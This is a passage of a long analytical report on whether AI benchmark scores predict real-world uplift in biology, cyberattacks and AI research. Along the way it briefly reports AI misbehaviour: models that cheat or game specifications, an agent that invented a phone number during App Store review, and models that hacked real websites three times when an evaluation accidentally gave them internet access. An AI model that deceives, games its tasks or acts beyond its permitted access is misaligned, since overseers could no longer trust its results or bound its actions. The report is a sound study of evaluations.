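P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. By the usual 5% standard, the models did not help novices complete the core workflow, which the team had registered in advance as the main outcome. They may well have helped with cell culture. The result in the last row is weaker evidence than it appears, because it leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and having a model could have affected who stayed. The team also tested several outcomes, which makes it more likely that one would pass the 5% mark by chance.

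### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core workflow. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates equal. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each. If novices had a 40% chance at each task, and the tasks were independent, about 6% would complete all three.

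Hong and colleagues had planned for far more completions, choosing the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) expected 12.0% and 27.0% for the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* examines how the same forecasters revised their views of biological risk after seeing the results.

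With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team calculated that if the models doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12.4%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If the models tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17.5%, it would detect the effect 73% of the time. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models that cut the success rate to about a quarter and with models that more than doubled it, but they are hard to reconcile with the jump to 40% that the trial's designers had in mind.

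The team also analysed all five tasks together, including a pipetting exercise and a measurement task outside the core. Their statistical model assumes that the effect of AI help differs between tasks but is probably similar, so the results for one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI help as with the internet alone. The 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) was 0.74 to 2.62. If 30% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 42% could do so with a language model, with an interval from 22% to 79%.

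The team also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the model group reached 21 of them, and model users finished cell culture about six days sooner on average. The pooled estimate deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the team devised it after seeing how few people had finished. But given that estimate, "no effect" is a poor description of the trial. The best guess is that the model helped modestly with individual tasks, most visibly with getting started, but did not enable many more people to do the whole job in eight weeks.

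One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says the result surprised many experts and describes it as a snapshot of mid-2025. In 2025, a much smaller trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory had also found no significant difference.

### Novices answering written questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' study. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between having language models and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills mostly did one longer task each, either with language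 models or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and people who repeat the figure tend to leave out that it is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, about three and a half times as high.

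On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the expert average of about 22%. Assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But assisted novices often did worse than the models alone, so they did not make full use of the models. On LAB-Bench, for example, assisted novices scored 42.2%, while the models scored 60.5%.

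The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the group with models scored 53.4% and the group without them scored 58.2%, too close to separate. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups received the key publication for the task at the start, so they had to interpret it but not search for it. The team had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others. Still, the explanation is plausible and fits the definition of uplift, since a model adds less when the person already has the right document.

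In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes asking what researchers measured in any AI safety evaluation and which claims that supports. Zhang and colleagues measured correct answers to benchmark questions. Their results are good evidence that a novice with mid-2025 models could obtain expert-level answers to questions someone else had written. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", which goes beyond what their tasks tested, and they acknowledge that the effect in a physical laboratory remains an open question. The written results come from only ten people, so the hundreds of answers provide a lot of information about the questions but less about how other novices would do.

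### When users have to write their own questions

A 2026 medical study in *Nature Medicine* found a much larger drop in performance between the model alone and people using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 members of the British public short medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The team randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

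When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group, who didn't use them. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%, again no better than the control group. Some users left out important symptoms. In many conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the user gave a different one as the answer.

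These models are old, and deciding whether to call an ambulance has little to do with virology. The study is still useful because it separates a model's knowledge from what an ordinary person can get out of it. These users got no benefit even when a model's own score was near-perfect, and the study had far more participants than the biology trials.

Zhang and colleagues' novices gained a great deal while the patients gained nothing, probably because a benchmark question already contains the relevant facts in the correct technical terms. A novice can give the question to the model almost unchanged, then spend hours comparing the answers of several models. Somebody with a headache, or with a flask of dying cells, has to decide what to tell the model.

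Hong and colleagues offer much the same explanation for the gap between benchmarks and their trial. Experts write the questions in tests like LAB-Bench, and an expert can also tell when an answer is wrong or what to ask next. The novices in the trial sent the models 23 prompts a day on average, but those who used them most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Two in five never uploaded an image, even though much of the work involves judging how something looks. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, the model users became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without models grew more convinced that they were missing something.

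In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deference works well when a model's answers are mostly right and better than the user's own. In one part of the Active Site trial, however, the models were often wrong about things users could not check, which made deference a poor policy.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, a team from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of what went wrong in the trial's DNA assembly task (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable way to join them. This step can be done entirely on a computer, so a language model ought to be most useful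 here.

Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Of those 56, only 12 went on to produce the right DNA. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it, as one would expect if manual skill were the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues looked instead at what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 who reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked.

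| | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Produced the right DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Failed at the planning step | 4 | 31 |
| Failed at the hands-on step | 44 | 17 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

On the new count, about two-thirds of the failures happened before hand skills could have made a difference. Hong and colleagues read the conversations and found that models often generated incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task, which suggests that the models were a cause. The benchmark scores were therefore misleading for reasons that have little to do with hand skills. Models that did well on LAB-Bench's cloning questions gave many novices bad advice on a real cloning problem.

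The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because some of the 31 people with faulty plans would have failed in the lab anyway. The 29 with good plans may also have been more careful workers than the rest. The model's advice does not always cause a faulty plan, since a novice can describe the problem badly or ignore a correct answer. The new count covers only the model group. The internet group had to choose among the same pieces of DNA, so recounting its results the same way would help show whether the models' advice was better than what people found online.

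The team also found that 2026 models, given the same problems, avoided several serious mistakes that mid-2025 models had made, including choosing the wrong pieces and the wrong method. The newer models also coped much better with badly written prompts. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial could show greater uplift.

If a 2026 model had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have produced the right DNA, twice as many as actually did. This rough estimate is optimistic for the reasons above, and it covers only the assembly task, one of three in the core workflow. Nobody in the reanalysis used a 2026 model at a bench, so the reanalysis shows only that these models give better advice.

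### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis bears on an older argument about how much people can learn from a written test. A model's score on written questions matters a good deal to the risk if the main obstacle to making a biological weapon is information, but it is nearly irrelevant if the main obstacle is skill that people can only acquire by practice or from a mentor.

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known case for the first position in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She studied past weapons programmes, including large, well-funded state programmes with trained staff, and found that they struggled to turn scientific knowledge into working weapons. Much of what the scientists knew depended on how a particular team worked, and could not be passed on in writing or moved elsewhere. On this view, a chatbot gives a novice the knowledge that was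 already easiest to get. Hong and colleagues add that sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which could explain YouTube's popularity.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio argue against relying on this barrier because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. In their view, basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Following a whole procedure in order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years, and they accept that this kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices. But they think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

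As evidence that ordinary people can learn those skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who each year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. These figures show that the skills are common among people with teachers and equipment. The figures are weaker evidence that someone could learn the skills alone, because a degree consists largely of supervision.

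The Active Site trial is better evidence on that point, and it partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices who had only the internet and no teaching succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, and they say the result challenges that assumption. Yet 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan for assembling DNA failed to carry it out, and more than nine in ten participants did not complete the core workflow.

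The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether a dangerous outcome requires expert judgement or only competent routine work, which the trial can't settle. Participants did the stages as separate exercises, some simplified, in a laboratory that somebody else had built and stocked, so the work was easier than it would be for a person starting from nothing. But they had only eight weeks, with no studying outside the sessions, and a determined person might take much longer. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

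### Trained biologists

A person with some training can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer, so a model might help a biologist more than a beginner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts this for people with university-level biology. In OpenAI's GPT-4 study, participants with doctorates gained 0.88 points in accuracy on a ten-point scale and students gained 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In the Active Site trial, prior experience made no detectable difference to how much the models helped with cell culture, but nearly all the participants were beginners.

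Anthropic has since run trials in which biologists with doctorates write a detailed plan for a difficult virology task and specialists grade it. In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. The published figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, include critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that model's system card, plans written with its help contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol.

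Two models have both a Virology Capabilities Test score and a measure of how much they helped people. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and users of Mythos Preview also had fewer critical failures. A developer would hope for this pattern, but two models can't establish a relationship. Users of Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5, so either the trials are noisy or newer models are not always more helpful.

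Both figures also come from written work, and a plan with few errors may still fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out. The laboratory trials described above tested novices. GovAI's article calls for researchers to start piloting designs for expert trials now, because many of the most serious scenarios involve experts and will be much harder to study.

Trained scientists also seem to get less help from AI in the laboratory than at a desk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it is helping them less in the laboratory. This finding is about ordinary science as it is practised now, and it doesn't measure how much a model could help someone who used it well.

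### What the scores predicted, and for which models

For the models of mid-2025, a high score on a biology benchmark was a good predictor of how well a novice using the model would answer similar written questions, though the novice usually did worse than the model alone. It was a poor predictor of whether the novice could complete a long laboratory task. The specialists and superforecasters who expected the models to more than double the completion rate were probably making roughly the same inference that safety teams make from benchmark scores, and they were too confident. Biologists with doctorates tended to produce better plans on paper when they used the newer, high-scoring models.

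It is unclear how far any of this applies to current models, because the advice has improved, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, and the tests have changed. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND analysis (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), finds that many biology benchmark tasks no longer provide information about new models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that specialists think are relevant to real risks, so a developer looking only at an average across all tasks could miss those gains.

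Newer tests come closer to laboratory work and still find large gaps in what AI agents can do. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench*, a different test from LAB-Bench, from 20 decisions in the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. They gave AI agents the evidence available at the time of each decision and asked what experiment to run next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the grading criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%). The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Choosing the next experiment is close to the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues put at the hard end of their scale. OpenAI introduced its own test of 100 routine laboratory tasks in November 2026, reasoning that benchmarks that use figures chosen for scientific papers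 may miss the ambiguity of everyday results (*Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*).

Anthropic judged in September 2026, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 still fell short of functionally replacing rare expert talent. Better trials could reduce that uncertainty, but they are slow. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out the following February, after the companies had released newer models. GovAI's article recommends running a trial about every six months to check the benchmarks, and says the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run one, more than the cost. Unlike a single trial of the best models available at the time, a series would include models with different scores, so it could show how much additional help to expect from each additional point on a benchmark.

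## From coding and security tests to cyberattacks and AI research

In the biology trials, people had to carry out the models' advice by hand. A model can attack a network or run a machine learning experiment entirely on a computer, so test scores are in some respects a better guide to real ability in cyber security and AI research. But real networks have defenders and real research projects seldom come with a marking scheme, so a large gap remains between tests and real work, and scores can overstate or understate what a model can do.

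### What a capture-the-flag test measures

A capture-the-flag task gives the player a small system with a deliberate weakness. The player must find a secret string of text, the flag, and a computer can mark the answer instantly. *Cybench* (2024) is a set of 40 such tasks. Their first solve times, which are how long the fastest human team took on each task, range from a few minutes to about a day.

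Most benchmarks lack a measure of difficulty like this. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that models rarely solve a slow task while failing quicker ones. An evaluator can therefore describe a model by the hardest task it solves reliably, which is easier to interpret than a percentage. The measure is imperfect, since some tasks are slow only because they are tedious, and others depend on a small piece of specialised knowledge.

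Cybench results also depend heavily on how evaluators run the test. In the original evaluation, most models solved some tasks with first solve times under 11 minutes but none with longer times. Later in 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models with its own supporting software. All five reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times up to 32 minutes. Both evaluations included GPT-4o and o1-preview, so better elicitation probably accounts for much of the improvement. Anyone relying on the original results would have underestimated both models.

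Cybench leaves out most of the steps in a real attack other than solving the puzzle. A player knows that the system has a weakness and that finding it will end the task, whereas a criminal has to choose a victim, get in, avoid detection, move through unfamiliar systems and turn the access into money. Government testers, including the UK institute, also use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to link many steps. A range tests more of what a real attack requires than separate puzzles do, but it is still easier than a real attack if nobody is defending the network.

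### Turning puzzle scores into probabilities

Murray and colleagues tried to replace informal inferences from benchmark scores to risk with numerical estimates. They started with a scenario in which a cybercrime group attacks a large American company, and divided it into six components: the number of groups, the number of attempts each makes, the probabilities of success at three successive stages, and the damage from a successful attack. They then studied only one of the probabilities, the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put it at 25% for a group without a language model.

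The team showed cybersecurity experts five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, the experts estimated how likely the criminal group would be to succeed with a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They assumed that the group had already got around the model's safeguards. The experts had 15 minutes per task to read the material, make a first estimate, discuss it and revise it.

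Seven of the twenty people invited stayed to the end, and the team excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. These are the final estimates of the other five, who worked in two separate groups.

| Hardest task the model can solve (first solve time) | Group A, three experts | Group B, two experts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
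| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Two groups had the same benchmark results but disagreed about how to extrapolate from them. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that developing real malware involves many connected problems, so solving isolated ones adds little.

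The disagreement matters because expected damage rises in proportion to this probability if the other five components stay the same. Group B's figure for the hardest task implies about 1.5 times as much damage as without a model, and Group A's average implies about 2.9 times as much. If a developer required stronger safeguards once the probability passed 50%, Group A's estimates would trigger them at the four-hour task, while Group B's would not trigger them at any of these tasks.

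Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a 40–65% chance of success with a model that solves everything in Cybench. But the five experts were split, and none gave a final estimate between 38% and 70% for the hardest task. The estimates within each group were also not independent. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the tasks kept getting harder.

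The numbers are far too uncertain to serve as a cut score, but the exercise was useful because it identified what the experts disagreed about. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't resolve the disagreement, and they recommend uplift studies of this step instead.

Later risk models use the same method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which counts 42 tasks in Cybench, describes how to convert an overall score when results for each task are unpublished. In its example, a model has solved 20 tasks, and the analysts count five untested ones as failures, giving a score of 20/42, or 48%. They assume that the model can solve the easiest 48% of the tasks, which puts its limit at a first solve time of about 21 minutes. They then use the risk estimate for the hardest task below that limit. This conversion adds another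 assumption, that a model solves tasks strictly in order of difficulty, to estimates that were already very uncertain.

### What happened outside the tests

There is some evidence that models can also use these skills on real software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, and signs that AI is finding them at scale. A disclosure is a report of a weakness, usually made so that the software's makers can fix it, and the spike may partly reflect people searching harder as well as having better tools. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one of Anthropic's evaluations unintentionally gave its models internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents the models hacked real websites. Three incidents are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that models can use such skills outside artificial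 puzzles.

Cybench scores also don't measure two of the six components in Murray and colleagues' scenario: the number of criminal groups and the number of attempts each makes. If models made ordinary attacks cheaper, both numbers could rise even if no model solved harder tasks. A company that looks only at its newest model's score on difficult tasks could therefore miss harm from older, cheaper models.

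### How coding tests became evidence about AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research because models that improve their successors could make every other danger arrive sooner. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety framework set the threshold for this capability at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or causing "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling. Coding benchmarks were an obvious place to look for evidence because researchers spend much of their time programming, and a computer can grade a program by running it.

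They measure only part of the job. Suppose coding takes up a share *f* of the time a project needs, and AI makes it *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If coding takes half the time in a research project and becomes ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the project's speed. The rest of the time is spent deciding what to try, waiting for experiments to finish and working out what the results mean, so a coding score is weak evidence of how fast the whole project will go.

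Coding scores also have less and less room to rise. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, Buntz (2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on a computer's command line, while GPT-5.5 scored 88.0. OpenAI acknowledged in Sol's system card that the model sometimes cheats.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a way around saturation. It combines many benchmarks into a single score using item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on the same scale. In the standard version, the probability that someone with ability *θ* succeeds on an item of difficulty *b* is

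1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply success depends on ability. With *a* set to 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. One point more ability raises that to 73%. But a model already three points above the item improves only from 95% to 98% when it gains another point. The easier benchmarks therefore stop providing much information, and the harder ones largely determine the scores of the best models. hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, notes that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks, and that Anthropic brought its own version into its safety evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview.

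Evaluators can plot the index against time to measure how fast models are improving. But a one-point gain near the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as a one-point gain lower down. Whether it does depends on the assumptions of the statistical model and on which benchmarks are included, most of which have clear instructions and a definite answer.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubling the pace of progress

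Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to cross the updated threshold. One is that the company's models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the following:

- Progress in overall capabilities is, or will be, at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly to research.
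- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend would probably lead to still more acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which counts as a ninefold increase overall. Two such years give an 81-fold increase, so a company that had doubled its rate of progress would achieve roughly that in one year. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

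For this threshold, an index built from benchmarks is one of the main measures of the outcome itself, the speed of progress. Other evidence is needed to establish what caused that speed. For biological weapons, by contrast, a benchmark score is an indirect sign of what people could achieve with the model.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that progress had not doubled. SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains. The remaining measures gave conflicting results for Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic system. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, which Mowshowitz estimates is worth about a month of progress. But on a test of substituting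 for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index underestimates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not polish its general skills.

METR staff then examined the private version of the report and other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk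 from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Someone who plots only the public models can argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but adding the internal models makes the acceleration much clearer. A benchmark index of public models may therefore have understated the pace of progress inside the company.

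In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and quotes the company's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted findings. Few outsiders can check those findings because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help competitors.

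Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring the work directly. Its three measures are how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company divides up its computing power. The first is much closer than a coding score to what evaluators are trying to measure. The figures come from inside Anthropic, which plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

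### Research without an answer key

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a more direct test of the inventive part of research, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents misjudged what was good enough to publish, used their resources badly and were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in the same ways in a further run, so Sol's record on Terminal-Bench was a poor guide to this kind of work. The judgments in both cases may be biased, because each judge was comparing the agents' work with their own.

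Models do better when a research problem has a clear numerical target. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to reduce the training time of a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the length of an existing training schedule, but Fable introduced new ideas and set a record. The task is a convenient benchmark, partly because it gives quick feedback and a number that everyone agrees on. As the title suggests, it also lets an agent satisfy the letter of the instructions without doing what the testers wanted.

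These results are compatible with METR's finding of much faster progress. Brinsa reports that most of the staff who worked on the Anthropic assessment judged that the doubling was in capabilities on well-specified tasks. A company can also speed up considerably while people still choose the questions. But faster engineering alone would not justify Anthropic in concluding that its models could replace its researchers.

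### Do coding tools make experts faster?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured uplift in ordinary programming. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects on which they had an average of five years' experience. The trial randomly allowed or prohibited AI tools for each task.

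The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 40% longer), but they believed it had made them faster. The models of early 2025 already did well on coding benchmarks, so the scores overstated how much the models would help these developers. The trial is a poor guide to how AI affects beginners or people working on unfamiliar code, who have more to learn from the model. It also counts against using staff surveys in place of measurements, since a survey of these developers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

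One participant explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk doing important or daunting work without AI, and because large open-ended tasks were hard to define in advance. If other developers did the same, the trial missed some of the work where AI would have helped most.

This problem became much worse in the follow-up, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Bowley (2026) writes in *METR's developer productivity research* that some developers had become so reliant on AI that they would not work without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% on the other half. If the tasks normally take equally long, the average saving is 30%, but if developers withhold the second half, the trial will measure only 10%.

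*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the follow-up data and estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models do seem to speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data suggest, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable. Quoting the 2025 slowdown as a fact about today's tools is therefore a mistake, as is quoting a precise speed-up from the follow-up.

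### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate AI capabilities. A task precise enough to mark automatically is also precise enough to train on, so scores can rise faster than useful ability. The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole freelance projects. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 on the coding test Terminal-Bench but completed only 6.3% of these projects, and Fable 5 completed 16.1%. The gap would matter to a client, but the two tests aren't fully comparable because the freelance projects include animation and architecture.

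Benchmarks underestimate a model when an incidental obstacle stops it, such as a web form that blocks automated visitors, or when the test allows too little time and money. Evaluators running hundreds of tasks can't afford to spend heavily on each one. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a single experiment in which agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

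Kapoor and colleagues recommend also giving agents a few long tasks in real settings, letting people remove incidental obstacles, and reading the records of what the agents did. In their first such test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The test cost about $1,000. Of this, $25 was spent on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it. The records also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for the review process, which a pass-or-fail score would not have revealed.

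Such tests show what an agent can do under good conditions, which makes them useful as an early warning. They are much weaker evidence of how often it will succeed. One success in one attempt is reasonably compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. That rate can matter a great deal when attempts are easy to repeat, since 20 independent attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success, but it would make the agent too unreliable to do an employee's job well.

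A safety team using this method would have to deal with other weaknesses. A person who helps an agent past an obstacle may do part of the work that the test was supposed to measure. The internet changes, so a later model might find a solution that wasn't available to an earlier one, and results from two groups running similar tests may not be properly comparable. Experts have to judge the output, and they may miss things in logs that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to define what they are measuring, record every intervention, report the costs and publish the logs. They expect benchmarks to remain useful alongside these tests, particularly for comparing models, because a handful of real-world attempts is a poor basis for comparison.

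## What a low score and a high score can each establish

A test that represents real work imperfectly can still be useful for a release decision, because a developer often only needs to know that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Concluding from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a rule-out inference, and concluding from a high score that it has the capability is a rule-in inference. Anthropic writes in the Claude Opus 4 system card that most of its evaluations are rule-out evaluations, and that rule-in evaluations are much harder to run because they typically involve trials with people.

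### The argument from a low score

Lawrence Chan of METR said in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify their releases. If a model can't pass a biology quiz, it seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. The full argument has four premises:

1. The dangerous task requires the tested skill.
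2. The test measures that skill.
3. The developer tested the model at its best.
4. The model scored low.
5. Therefore the model cannot do the dangerous task.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 include awkward cases for several of them.

On LAB-Bench, the company set the cut score at human level on all four parts it used. Opus 4 reached human level on three but fell well short on the figure questions, so it stayed below the cut score. That is reassuring only if an attacker needs the model to read figures, and a person can usually describe a figure to it. When a developer requires a model to pass every part to reach the cut score, one weak skill can keep the model below it, even if an attacker could easily do without that skill.

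The second premise is doubtful when a marking scheme rewards a particular way of working, because a lower mark for using a different method is poor evidence of lower skill. On a test of evading DNA synthesis screening, Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower on one criterion than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed the drop to differences in how the newer models approach molecular biology techniques, which it was still investigating.

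A short test can also make it uncertain whether a score is low. Anthropic tested models on 33 questions about biological weapons and set the threshold at matching or beating experts on 27. Opus 4 did so on 17. With so few questions, the standard error is about three questions, so a gap of ten is too large to be explained by an unlucky selection of questions. Sonnet 3.7 scored 18, but one question is too small a gap to show a difference in ability between it and Opus 4. Anthropic also warned that the results were highly variable because specialists graded the answers by hand.

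### Testing a model at its best

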